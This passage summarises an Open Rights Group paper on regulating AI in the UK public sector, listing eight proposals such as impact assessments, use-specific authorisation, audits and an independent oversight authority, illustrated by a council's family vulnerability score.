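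The Open Rights Group had earlier asked Parliament to extend individual rights to partly automated decisions. Its newer proposals place more responsibility on the state. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper that the group published in August, argues that members of the public should not have the burden of discovering and challenging harmful systems. He makes eight proposals:

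- impact assessments before deployment, covering equality, data protection and human rights
- expiry dates for approvals of high-risk systems
- authorisation for specified uses, with a fresh decision before any new use
- periodic audits
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- procurement rules that prevent dependence on one supplier
- open-source alternatives to commercial systems
- an independent oversight authority with enforcement powers

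If authorisation covered only specified uses, the council that developed a vulnerability score for families would have needed new approval before applying it to single people. Mackenzie-Gray Scott also suggests that audits could include expert technical evidence for judicial review cases. Claimants would then depend less on what the public body had chosen to record.
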